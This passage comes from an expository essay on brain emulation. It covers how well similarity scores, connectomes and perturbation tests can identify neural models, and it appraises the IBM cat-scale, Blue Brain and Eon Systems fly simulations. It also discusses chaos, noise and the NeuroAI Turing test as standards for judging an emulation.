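where the double bars give the overall size of a table of numbers. CKA is stricter than regression in general, but it also equals 1 in this example.

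*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested whether these scores can identify the right model when it is among the candidates. The researchers replaced the brain with an artificial vision network whose design they knew, sampled 3,000 units from each of its layers, and scored six candidate networks against them. One candidate always had the same design as the target, but its training had usually started from different random weights. The test was easier than any on a real brain because the simulated recordings had no noise and a candidate is unlikely to match a brain's design exactly.

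Under regression, the right design scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one did for several layers in three of the networks. In one case, the target was ResNet18, which passes signals in one direction only, and CORnet-S, which has feedback connections, scored highest. A neuroscientist with this result would have concluded that the target contained feedback. Under CKA, the right design scored highest each time, though some wrong designs came close. Its margin grew when the team included every unit instead of a sample.

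In the more realistic case where no candidate matches exactly, a score may not identify even the general type of network. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, with 14 transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. For many of the layers tested, neither score separated the two types reliably. For example, the difference in CKA was not significant for seven layers of ResNet34, a convolutional network, or for seven layers of a large transformer.

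Networks with very different designs also had nearly the same scores on recordings from real brains, with a standard deviation below 0.03 in three visual areas of the macaque brain. In a fourth area, V1, networks built with known properties of that area scored clearly better. Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet, an early vision network, predicted the brain about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. Since AlexNet isn't built like a brain, a score at that level isn't good evidence that a model has the brain's design.

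Photographs and pictures of objects separated the candidate models better than textures and noise did, even in early layers. Han and colleagues also suggest designing images for which two particular models make different predictions. For example, changing two distant parts of an image together could show whether a network combines them early or late.

Power spectra can hide even larger differences. *Large Deviations Approach to Random Recurrent Neuronal Networks* (2020) analyses two populations of neurons whose activity has the same spectrum. In this case, the strengths of the connections within and between the populations affect each population's spectrum only through the sum

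$$g_{\text{within}}^2 + g_{\text{between}}^2.$$

If a population's input from its own cells and its input from the other population sum to 3, all of it could come from either source. When the true populations were connected only to each other, the fitted model had almost no connection between them.

### What a connectome adds

Wiring maps reduce the number of different models that can fit the same recordings because they fix the largest group of unknowns. A network of 1,000 neurons has up to a million possible connections. If each neuron also has two unknown properties, such as its threshold and how steeply its firing rises with input, knowing the connections leaves only 2,000 numbers to find.

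Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how many neurons researchers would need to record to predict the activity of the rest. They gave a "student" network the wiring of a "teacher" network but not the properties of its neurons. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons and checked its predictions for the others. Two of the teachers used real wiring from flies, one from a circuit that controls movement in larvae and one from the system that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

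Recording a small number of neurons was enough to predict the unrecorded ones well above chance, but the predictions failed without the wiring. The number of recorded neurons needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity (how many independent patterns it combines), not on the size of the network. If 100,000 neurons rise and fall in the same few patterns as 1,000 neurons do, the larger network doesn't need more recordings. The theory also identifies which neurons are most useful to record.

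This is encouraging for emulation, since nobody can record every neuron in a large brain. But a connectome alone often allowed several solutions, according to the abstract of an earlier talk on this work on the seminar site World Wide (2024). The student also received the teacher's own connections, whereas modellers of real brains have to infer the signs and strengths of connections, as the review *Connectomes* points out. Brains whose activity combines many independent patterns would also require more recordings.

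Even partial wiring information can help. In the simulated zebrafish of *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, one group of neurons takes its input from another. The highest-scoring model without wiring information largely missed this input and relied on false connections within the receiving group. A second model received a list of which connections between the groups existed, but not their strengths, and it recovered the signs and the pattern of strengths. When the researchers pushed the activity to its maximum and let it settle, the second model followed the true circuit closely, while the first oscillated.

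### Perturbation tests

A perturbation test pushes a circuit out of its normal state, and it can distinguish between models that fit ordinary recordings equally well. In the earlier example of ten neurons in a row, suppose the experimenter silences the readout neuron for one step while the pulse is still travelling. The real neuron becomes active again at the next step because the row is still exciting it, but the model neuron stays silent because it depended on its own activity.

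Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) ran an unusually thorough test of this kind on the worm *C. elegans*. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, they used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording calcium activity in the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results differed from the predictions of models based on the worm's wiring. Experiments with mutant worms showed that part of the difference came from signals that travel outside synapses, which a wiring map doesn't include. The atlas also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

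The worm results are consistent with Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, whose simulated networks had no signals outside their connections. But they mean the theory applies to a real brain only as far as the connectome captures the important interactions.

Perturbations can also test models of the mammalian cortex. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues compared standard recurrent networks with networks trained under biological constraints in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*. The constrained networks better predicted the effects of changing neurons' activity with light, which their training had not included.

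Comparing repeated fits is an easier but weaker check. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* trained networks several times to produce the same set of brain-like rhythms. In every run, the cells that produced the slow theta rhythm stayed largely separate from the rest, but how the networks switched between faster rhythms depended on the random starting point. If a mechanism changes from run to run, the data don't determine it, but a mechanism that appears in every run may still be wrong. In the study by Qian and colleagues, for example, different fitting methods repeatedly produced false attractors.

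### One model or a family of models

Degeneracy may be a property of brains as well as a weakness of models. Golowasch and colleagues measured three potassium conductances in the same identified neuron in 22 crabs, and each varied between animals by a factor of about three or four. If healthy crabs differ this much, no single set of parameters is correct for that neuron in every crab. An emulation of a typical brain would then need to be a family of models, each with its own combination of values.

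In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether Prinz and colleagues had shown that real circuits are built with such different parameters, and whether a database of simulations can answer that question. This is a reasonable objection, because the simulations show only what could work. The crab measurements are more direct evidence that channels vary, but they don't show that synapses vary as widely as in the models.

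Several methods now produce many models that fit the same recordings. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* trains a neural network to estimate which combinations of 31 parameters in a model of the pyloric circuit fit the recordings. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* generates many versions of one neuron from its spike times. The amounts of each ion channel often differ severalfold between versions, much as they do between real neurons, but a full test would compare the whole distribution with measurements from many similar cells.

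A family of models that fits the recordings may include some that resemble no animal's brain. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* reports 47 model networks that reproduced how the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, makes similar inputs easier to tell apart. In one, the mossy cells, a type of excitatory neuron in this region, never fired. Recording from mossy cells during the task would show whether that network should stay in the family.

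An emulation of one individual needs more than a family of models that fit the recordings. Different animals may have different parameters, but each animal has only one set at any given time, so a range of fitted values reflects the researchers' uncertainty about that set. Which values they choose matters when conditions change. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) notes that neurons that behave alike in isolation can respond very differently to the same disturbance. Two models could match a person's recordings equally well but predict different effects from a drug.

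The number of models that fit also depends on how much error the modeller accepts. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searched a connectome-based model for small circuits that could still perform a task. With an error limit of 0.05, it found only one circuit of minimum size. With a limit of 0.10, it found at least three, each with 148 or 149 neurons. Removing one particular neuron from the first circuit raised the error to 0.91, so that neuron had seemed essential, but two of the circuits found with the looser limit lacked it. Replacing it with a different neuron brought the error down to 0.08, which is within the looser limit but not the stricter one.

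## What justifies calling a model biologically plausible?

When several models fit the recordings equally well, researchers often prefer the one they consider biologically plausible. The phrase can mean that the model's parts resemble biological parts, that its parameter values come from experiments, that its activity looks realistic, that its learning rule could run in living tissue, or only that nothing known rules the model out. A model can meet any one of these criteria and fail the others.

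The carbon-copy entry reproduced a neuron's spike times without modeling a neuron. The Fudan model of the human brain contains 86 billion neurons, but a program chose their connections at random. Shiu and colleagues took the wiring of their fly model from a real brain, yet they don't expect its firing rates to be accurate.

Even measured parameters vary in quality. A value may come from the cell the model represents, from other cells of the same type, or from another species. Combining good measurements can also produce a bad model, as Golowasch and colleagues found when they averaged channel amounts.

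The weakest justification is that no known evidence rules the model out, because this depends on how thoroughly anyone has looked for such evidence. Suppose a model needs a direct connection between two types of cell, and 10% of pairs of these cells have one. Experimenters who test five pairs have a probability of $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ of missing it, so finding no connection hardly counts against the model. If they test 50 pairs, the probability falls to about 0.005. A model of a little-studied brain region can therefore seem more plausible than a model of a well-studied one because there are fewer known facts that could contradict it.

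### Learning rules that tissue could run

Arguments about plausible learning mostly concern backpropagation, the method that trains most artificial neural networks. Take a simple network with inputs $\mathbf{x}$, hidden neurons $\mathbf{h} = W_1\mathbf{x}$ and outputs $\mathbf{y} = W_2\mathbf{h}$. If $\mathbf{e}$ is the target output minus the actual one and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning, the connections change by

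$$\Delta W_2 = \eta\,\mathbf{e}\,\mathbf{h}^\top, \qquad \Delta W_1 = \eta\,(W_2^\top \mathbf{e})\,\mathbf{x}^\top.$$

The difficulty is the term $W_2^\top \mathbf{e}$. Suppose a hidden neuron has connections of strength 0.5 and −2 to two outputs, whose errors are 1 and 0.3. Its share of the error is $0.5 \times 1 - 2 \times 0.3 = -0.1$, which determines how its incoming synapses should change. The calculation uses the strengths of its outgoing synapses, which are at the far end of the axon. Biologists know of no signal that carries this information back precisely enough.

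*Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) replaced $W_2^\top$ with a fixed table of random numbers. The networks still learned, because the forward connections adjusted until the random feedback became useful. This removes one objection to backpropagation in the brain, but it isn't evidence that the brain uses the altered rule.

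An implausible learning rule doesn't count against a model that uses it only for fitting. Lappalainen and colleagues trained their network of the fly's visual system by gradient descent to find parameter values that nobody had measured, without claiming that flies learn to see motion this way. The rule does matter if the model is supposed to learn as the animal does, which Sandberg and Bostrom require from level 4 upward on their success scale.

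### Is the term worth keeping?

Love (2021), in *Levels of Biological Plausibility*, considers claims of biological plausibility empty. The parts of any mechanism have parts of their own, so a more detailed model can always make an existing one look unrealistic. A point neuron lacks ion channels, a model with ion channels lacks the proteins that form them, and the term "plausible" does not specify how much detail is enough. Love recommends that researchers state which findings a model should account for and then use model selection to choose between candidates.

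This is a good argument against ranking models by their amount of detail. It is weaker against a claim that states its level of detail, such as "The model reproduces this fly's wiring, synapse by synapse." An anatomist can check that claim, and the definition of emulation already requires a stated level of detail. Model selection also can't always settle the choice on its own, because degenerate models fit the same recordings. Anatomical measurements can help modellers choose between them, if they treat the measurements as findings that the model has to match.

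In *Is Realistic Neuronal Modeling Realistic?*, Almog and Korngreen (2016) tested three publicly available models of the same kind of cell, a large pyramidal neuron from the deep cortex, on three simple computational tasks. From the results and a partial survey of other published models, they concluded that existing detailed models are ad hoc and work poorly outside the problems they were built for. Similarly, Druckmann and colleagues found that models fitted to one kind of current failed on another. Realistic branches and channels therefore do not guarantee that a model will behave like the cell under new conditions.

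In *The Use and Abuse of Large-Scale Brain Models*, Eliasmith and Trujillo (2014) recommend that modellers tie large models closely to behaviour and use methods that let them vary the amount of detail. Eliasmith has a stake in the first recommendation because his group built Spaun, a model with 2.5 million simple neurons that performs eight tasks, including recognising digits and drawing its answers with a simulated arm. The group calculated Spaun's connections from the functions each part should perform, so its behaviour is not evidence that a brain has the same wiring.

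The second guideline is a way to find out what a detail contributes. In *BioSpaun* (2016), Eliasmith and colleagues replaced some of Spaun's neurons with compartmental ones. The model performed its tasks about as well as before, so the added detail was unnecessary for tasks such as recognising digits. They did need it to simulate a drug that blocks sodium channels and observe the drug's effect on behaviour.

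### Three models and the sources of their numbers

Listing where a model's parts and numbers came from is more informative than calling it plausible. Three well-publicised models show how much these sources differ. Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009), at IBM, described a simulation larger than a cat's cortex in *The Cat Is Out of the Bag*. Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015) presented the Blue Brain Project's model of a piece of rat cortex in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*. In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released videos of a virtual fruit fly, which it described in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

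| | IBM, 2009 | Blue Brain, 2015 | Eon Systems, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | Average connections between cell types in cat visual cortex | Shapes, densities and electrical responses of young rats' neurons, and a small share of the connection types | Which neurons connect in one fly's brain, and through how many synapses |
| Inferred | Individual connections, and the use of one local pattern throughout | Nearly all individual connections, and the properties of most synapse types | Whether each neuron excites or inhibits, the strength of each connection, and how brain activity maps to movement |
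| Tuned | Simple equations that imitate typical firing patterns | Channel amounts in each neuron model, and the network's calcium level and background input | One overall synaptic strength, and the trained networks that link the parts |
| Left out | Dendrites, detailed ion channels, a body | Learning, non-neuronal cells, direct electrical connections, the rest of the brain | Learning, the nerve cord, hormone-like signals, electrical differences between neurons |

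### The cat-scale dispute

IBM's simulation had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, or about 5,500 per neuron, and ran on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors. Each neuron was modeled as a single point, with equations that imitate firing patterns but don't represent the ion channels that produce them. Its synapses could become lastingly stronger or weaker with use, which is a basis for learning. Blue Brain's synapses change only briefly after use, and the Eon fly's don't change at all. The IBM paper's main results concern computing, such as how well the software used the machine's memory and how its speed changed with the size of the network.

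Markram called the announcement a hoax in a letter to IBM that he also sent to journalists. He objected that the neurons had no branches and no detailed ion channels, that the synapses were trivial, and that researchers had run such simulations for decades. He thought the result did not come close to an ant's brain.

The paper's literal claim, that the simulation had more neurons and synapses than a cat's cortex, was correct. Markram was right that this doesn't show whether the network works like a cat's brain. But simple neurons are a poor reason to dismiss a model, since Shiu and colleagues used similarly simple neurons and their model correctly predicted the results of new experiments. The more serious problems with the IBM simulation are that it used average connections instead of any cat's actual wiring, and that nobody tested it against a cat's recorded activity or behaviour. The definition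 of a minimal brain emulation allows the simulation's point neurons but requires a connectome, so the simulation would not qualify.

### Blue Brain's rat cortex

The Blue Brain model represents about 0.29 cubic millimetres of the part of the cortex that handles touch in a two-week-old rat. It has about 31,000 neurons, classified into 55 types by shape and 207 types by shape and electrical behaviour together. The neurons form about 8 million connections through 37 million synapses.

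The team had no wiring map of this tissue. They filled the volume with slightly varied digital copies of about a thousand reconstructed neurons and found every place where an axon came close to a dendrite. There were far too many, so a program removed some until the density of synapses and the number per connection matched measured values. The wiring statistics therefore come from biological data, but no particular connection corresponds to one in a rat.

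This method assumes that cell shapes, together with a few statistics, largely determine which cells connect. Kasthuri, Hayworth and colleagues (2015) tested a simpler form of that assumption in *Saturated Reconstruction of a Volume of Neocortex*. They traced a tiny piece of mouse cortex with an electron microscope and found that closeness alone doesn't predict which cells share a synapse. Blue Brain's method uses more than closeness, so the finding doesn't refute its model, but it does mean the model may lack specific patterns of connection that closeness and average counts can't supply.

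Markram and colleagues report that the network reproduced a range of experiments "without parameter tuning". This is true in a limited sense. They fitted each type of neuron to recordings from single cells, but did not then readjust the neurons to make the network's activity match. This is a real strength, because it makes the network results closer to predictions than to fits. But they did explore different calcium concentrations and levels of background input, which together determine whether the network fires in synchronised bursts or irregularly. Those settings have a biological justification, because calcium levels are lower in a living brain than in the usual slice experiment, but they greatly affect the activity.

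Science magazine reported on the model under the headline *Virtual rat brain fails to impress its critics*. The main complaint was that assembling so much data had taught neuroscientists little about what the cortex does. The model also fails Eliasmith and Trujillo's first guideline, since a slab of cortex with no senses or muscles can't produce behavior.

The best-known defence is *The Scientific Case for Brain Simulations* (2019) by Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues, including Felix Schürmann, one of Blue Brain's leaders. They argue that simulations are needed to connect experiments on single neurons with recordings from whole systems. They also distinguish the simulator, which is software, from the candidate models run on it, and want simulators at several levels of detail. In their view, each candidate model should predict spikes as well as the electric, magnetic and optical signals measured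 in population recordings, so that researchers can reject or refine it.

This paper makes a convincing case for building simulators and testing models on them. It doesn't support any particular model, and doesn't claim to. Predicting several kinds of signal from the same simulated currents is a stricter test than matching just one, though it can't determine how individual cells contribute to a population's signal.

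### The Eon Systems fly

Eon connected three existing parts: the FlyWire map of an adult fly's brain, the spiking model of Shiu and colleagues, and NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body that runs in a physics simulator. Philip Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports launch figures of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Other accounts give 139,255 neurons, the size of the whole map, but the published model simulated 127,400 of them.

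Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) described the fly as "uploaded" and credited it with "91% behavior accuracy". It attributed this to the connections, weights based on the number of synapses, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. It also admitted that the motor neurons couldn't be traced because the scan hadn't included the body. The company instead connected brain activity known to accompany certain movements to the virtual body's controls.

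The 91% probably describes a brain model without a body, not the virtual fly, because it matches the share of correct predictions that Shiu and colleagues reported for such a model in 2024. A score for a virtual fly would have to compare its movements, such as the timing of its steps or its path towards food, with those of real flies.

Accounts also conflict over training. The Decoder contrasted Eon's approach with earlier projects that relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. As late as December, Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) stated that Eon had not fitted millions of parameters to a reward signal. But The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that the company used deep reinforcement learning to join the pieces, training networks to imitate a walking fly. If so, the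 leg movements came largely from training, and the connectome may have influenced little more than when the fly walked or turned.

This is more likely because the FlyWire map covers only the brain. It leaves out the nerve cord, which is roughly equivalent to a spinal cord and contains circuits that generate the rhythm of walking. The newer map of a male fly includes both, with 166,700 neurons. Nexithon reports that only about 40% of that map's synaptic connections have corrected neurons at both ends, so even measured wiring is still quite uncertain.

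The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the virtual body in this way might produce a walking fly. Since Eon had not published the details, nobody could tell whether its connectome did better than a random one. *The digital sphinx*, a preprint, demonstrates the problem by connecting a network based on the worm's connectome to a fly's body through a trainable interface, then using reinforcement learning to make the fly walk. Worms have no legs, so their wiring can't have evolved to control them. If this hybrid walks, a simulated fly's walking can't by itself show that the fly's connectome is responsible.

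A suitable control would keep the body and the training the same but shuffle the connectome. Suppose the real wiring scored 0.91 for lifelike movement and the shuffled wiring scored 0.90. With the shuffled version as the baseline and 1 as a perfect score, the real wiring would achieve only

$$\frac{0.91 - 0.90}{1 - 0.90} = 0.1.$$

As a control, Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths in their feeding model, which nearly abolished its response to sugar. Eon would need to run the same control for walking and grooming.

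Other critics objected mainly to the word "uploaded". According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, some neuroscientists accused the company of misleading conduct and gross misrepresentation. Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and took part in the mouse cortex study described above, said he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence (Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*). Carboncopies called the work a clever integration that falls short of a functional upload, and said validation should examine the network's internal activity as well as behaviour.

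Eon has conceded part of this. Two days after the announcement, it called the fly a work in progress and a first step. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the fly was not a full copy, and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". The brain model has a better claim to being biologically plausible than the whole virtual fly, because its wiring was measured and many of its predictions were confirmed in living flies, but it can't learn.

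### A rating on ten dimensions

Zanichelli and colleagues rated 12 landmark simulations on ten biological dimensions instead of giving each a single label for biological plausibility. No simulation scored high on all ten. They found strong modelling of connectivity but limited validation against behaviour.

A profile prevents success in one respect from hiding failure in another. The IBM simulation had learning synapses but no measured wiring, and the Eon fly has measured wiring but no learning synapses, so a single average could make them look equally realistic. But even a profile doesn't show which gaps matter. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unresolved whether a faithful emulation needs biological details such as non-neuronal cells, direct electrical connections and particular proteins. A low score for neuropeptides might not matter in a model of a fast reflex, but the absence of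 one neuropeptide probably caused an error in the fly feeding model.

They recommend starting with detailed models of small animals. Researchers would collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies. To find out which details a faithful model needs, they would remove one feature at a time and score the model again on held-out data. The results would provide evidence for how much weight to give each dimension. The worm's heavy use of graded voltages suggests that these weights might differ between species.

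### Does predicting brain activity explain it?

In November 2026 the Journal of Neuroscience published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about foundation models, large networks trained on large amounts of brain data. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford, Neuralink and others had released or begun building such models that year, and that several teams were spending tens of millions of dollars. Brunton and Mineault disagreed about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body.

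The Society for Neuroscience's *Featured Panel Sessions* summarises the two positions in the programme for their live session. Brunton argues that brains evolved to control bodies, so studying neural computation without a body limits what researchers can learn. Mineault replies that foundation models are creating a shared data collection in which prediction makes mechanistic insight possible. He can hold this view without treating a high score as an explanation. He was also the reviewer who found that the game-playing flies were not uploads.

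A model can predict a neuron's activity without capturing what causes it, and such a model can fail when an experimenter intervenes. Suppose a mouse's alertness drives both its running speed and a neuron's activity. A model can then predict the neuron's activity from the running speed, and will do well on held-out data as long as the mouse runs freely. If an experimenter sets the speed with a motorised treadmill and alertness no longer tracks it, the prediction fails, because running never caused the neuron to fire. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that a causal explanation consists of relationships that survive such interventions, and that finding them requires measuring and manipulating a system's components, which predictive models alone can't replace.

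Mineault's side reasonably answers that predictive models can suggest the interventions. Researchers can search millions of stimuli on a computer and try only the most informative on an animal. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes work with leading vision models that appeared to predict brain activity equally well. The models differed when researchers used them to produce images meant to control neurons' firing precisely and showed those images to monkeys. Control is a harder test than prediction, but changing an image intervenes only on the input. It can reveal that a model responds wrongly without showing which cells or connections are responsible.

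The mouse visual cortex model of Wang and colleagues is the best evidence so far that prediction can lead to knowledge about mechanism, since its learned weights contained information about cell types that it had not been given. Yet *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out that the model has the usual problems of identifying a mechanism and interpreting it causally. The paper treats foundation models as benchmarks for mechanistic models and complements to them, which seems right because a mechanistic model that predicts far worse than a foundation model is clearly missing something, even if the foundation model can't show what.

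A separate objection is that a successful model may be too complicated to understand. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* compares such models with Newton's laws, which are short enough that you can use them to explain to a child why pulling in your arms makes you spin faster on a chair. A network with a huge number of parameters may have no such summary. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) likewise argues that predictive success doesn't guarantee scientific understanding. But the objection applies to emulations too. A perfect emulation of a fly would be at least as complicated as the fly's brain, and researchers would still have to work out how it works.

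### Does a brain model need a body?

The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues for including the body. Its first argument is that signals in the nervous system rarely travel in just one direction. Even the relay between the eye and the visual cortex gets most of its inputs from places other than the retina, including the cortex. An animal's movements also change what it senses next, so its brain partly determines its own input.

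This feedback can badly mislead a model fitted to the brain alone. Suppose a brain turns a sensory signal $s$ into a command $u$, and the body's movement then changes the signal:

$$u = ks + n, \qquad s = -gu + d.$$

Here $n$ is the brain's own variability and $d$ is disturbance from outside. Let $k = 2$ and $g = 0.5$. If all the variation comes from outside, so that $n = 0$, a plot of $u$ against $s$ is a line with a slope of 2, which is the brain's true response. If all of it comes from the brain, so that $d = 0$, then $s = -0.5u$ and the slope is −2. A model fitted to data from this second case would match them perfectly, but it would represent the inverse of the body's effect instead of the brain's response, and would show inhibition where the true response is excitatory. Recording the disturbances, or adding known ones, would expose the error.

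Some questions don't require a full body. The ZAPBench fish was paralysed, and an isolated piece of retina has no muscles to control. *Breaking the jar* itself notes that the nervous system has bottlenecks, such as the cells that carry all the retina's output and the motor neurons that carry every command to the muscles. Modellers can build the parts on either side of a bottleneck separately, at different levels of detail, and join them later.

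Adding a body can also make a poor brain model look good. *Breaking the jar* describes a recently dead trout that undulates in a current and surges upstream towards a rock, driven only by the swirling water and the mechanics of its body. A virtual fish might therefore swim convincingly whatever network controlled it. Walking on flat ground is also a weak test, because a nerve cord can produce a rhythm without feedback from the legs. Uneven ground would test an embodied fly better, since the model would have to combine that rhythm with signals from the legs to recover from each stumble. Experimenters could then compare its recoveries with those of real flies.

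## How close is close enough for an emulation?

A real fly wouldn't recover from a stumble the same way twice, and a simulated fly won't recover exactly as the real one does. Any test of an emulation therefore needs a rule for how much difference to allow. Even a nearly perfect model would soon fail a rule that required it to do what the brain does at every moment.

### Why an exact match cannot last

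In a chaotic system, a tiny difference between two states grows exponentially until the states are no more alike than two unrelated ones. If the difference starts at $\delta_0$ and doubles every $T$ milliseconds, then after $t$ milliseconds it is

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0 \, 2^{t/T}.$$

Suppose a model's voltage for one neuron is wrong by a thousandth of a millivolt, and the error doubles every 10 milliseconds. After 100 milliseconds the error is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times larger, or about 1 millivolt. After 150 milliseconds it is about 33 millivolts, enough to change whether the neuron fires. Better measurements would not help much, because an initial error a thousand times smaller would reach the same size only about 100 milliseconds later. To keep the error under 1 millivolt for a full second, the initial error would have to be about $10^{-30}$ millivolts.

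Sandberg and Bostrom cite work showing that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and they think it very plausible that the brain does too. *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) supports this with recordings from living rats. In the part of the cortex that processes touch from the whiskers, one extra spike in one neuron leads to about 28 extra spikes among the cells it connects to. If each of those spikes did the same, there would be about 22,000 extra spikes after three steps. Activity doesn't grow this way, presumably because inhibition limits it, but inhibition would not restore the pattern of spikes that would have occurred without the extra one. London and colleagues calculated that such amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to any stimulus.

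A simulation, unlike a living brain, can be returned to an earlier state and run again. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) did this with the Blue Brain model of rat cortex in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*. They saved the model's complete state and restarted it twice, changing only the random numbers that determine, for example, whether a synapse releases its transmitter. Within 20 milliseconds, the average voltage difference between the two runs was more than half as large as the difference between unrelated runs. After about 400 milliseconds, no significant trace of the shared starting point remained.

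They then fixed the random numbers, so that two runs would be identical unless someone disturbed one of them. A single extra spike still made the runs diverge completely, though more slowly, and so did a weak pulse of current that initially shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds. The divergence times may be wrong for real cortex, since the model's connections are mostly inferred, but the sensitivity to one spike agrees with the recordings from rats.

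A strong stimulus can make spikes predictable again for a while. When Nolte and colleagues fed spike trains recorded from a rat's thalamus during whisker movements into the model, some neurons fired at almost the same millisecond on every run. The runs still diverged as fast as before, but the input repeatedly realigned these neurons' spikes across runs. A fair test would therefore require an emulation to match individual spikes shortly after a stimulus, and only their statistics at other times.

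Researchers disagree about how much a mistimed spike matters. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex mostly uses firing rates, because precise spike times would be lost in the noise. Nolte and colleagues concluded that it can use both rates and precise times. *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* (2025) found that making one neuron fire rapidly in awake mice changed activity across the surrounding network, and that the origin of the extra spikes could be decoded from the response. The effects of a few spikes are therefore not always pure noise, and an emulation that matches only the firing rates might lose some information.

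### An error smaller than the brain's own noise

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a less strict standard for chaotic systems, since the brain works despite its noise. A model would count as an emulation if its errors were smaller than the brain's own noise. Its activity would then be practically indistinguishable from activity the original brain could have produced.

A model's error can matter even when it is smaller than the neuron's noise, because noise averages out over repeated measurements and a constant error doesn't. Suppose a neuron's voltage varies randomly with a standard deviation of 3 millivolts, and the model's voltage varies by the same amount but averages 1 millivolt higher. The best possible guess about whether a single measurement came from the neuron or the model would be right only 57% of the time. With the average of 100 independent measurements from the same source, it would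 be right 95% of the time. The constant error could also make the model fire at a different rate from the neuron.

It is therefore better to test directly whether a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, can tell the model's responses from the brain's. Researchers would show an animal the same stimulus many times and run the model on it equally often. They would train the classifier on some of the real and simulated responses and test it on the rest. The model passes if the classifier does no better than guessing. With 200 test responses, half of them simulated, guessing would give an average accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. A result of 54% could easily be luck, but 60% would show that the model differs from the brain.

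The brain also changes between repeats as the animal tires or learns. If the classifier can distinguish the morning's real responses from the afternoon's with 60% accuracy, it would be unfair to fail a model whose responses can be distinguished from real ones with the same accuracy. Unlike the scaled coincidence factor, this test doesn't favour a model without noise, because all of that model's runs are identical and a classifier would easily distinguish them from real responses.

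A pass means little if the recording is poor. The simulated responses have to include the sensor's noise, or the classifier will distinguish them from real recordings by its absence. But if that noise is very large, as it often is in EEG, it can hide any error in the model. The standard refers to the brain's noise, so the sensor's noise has to be smaller than the brain's.

In some parts of the brain, neurons respond with very little noise. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded neurons in mice that were using their whiskers to touch objects. More than 70% of the spikes came in brief periods just after a touch, and the number of spikes per touch often varied as little as mathematically possible for its average. For example, a cell that averages 0.8 spikes per touch varies least if it fires once on 80%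 of touches and stays silent on 20%. A model that fired at random with the same average (a Poisson process) would stay silent on 45% of touches. The noise-level standard would rule out this model after a modest number of touches, even though its average firing rate is exactly right.

### As different as two brains

Another approach is to allow a model to differ from a brain as much as one brain differs from another. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a common standard for models of the brain. The name refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine's conversation can pass for a person's. The NeuroAI version applies to internal activity as well as behaviour.

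Let $X_i$ be the responses of animal $i$ to a set of stimuli, $X_m$ the model's responses to the same stimuli, and $\mathcal{M}$ a measure of how far apart two sets of responses are. The test compares two collections of distances:

$$\Delta_{\text{organism}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_m, X_i)\}.$$

The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two collections and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

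This changes how good a score looks. Suppose a model predicts an animal's neurons with a noise-corrected correlation of 0.72. Against a noise ceiling of 1, there is plenty of room for improvement. But if another animal's brain predicts the same neurons at only 0.80, the model has already reached 90% of that level. Feather and colleagues summarise how current models compare with this yardstick:

| Recordings | Best models compared with another brain |
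|---|---|
| Object-recognition area of macaque cortex, and human functional MRI with natural stimuli | About 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex | Nearly 90% |
| Rodent medial entorhinal cortex, which helps with navigation | Close |
| Human auditory cortex, functional MRI | Clearly lower |
| Primate dorsomedial frontal cortex | Far lower |

They conclude that some popular vision benchmarks are nearly exhausted and that the field needs harder ones.

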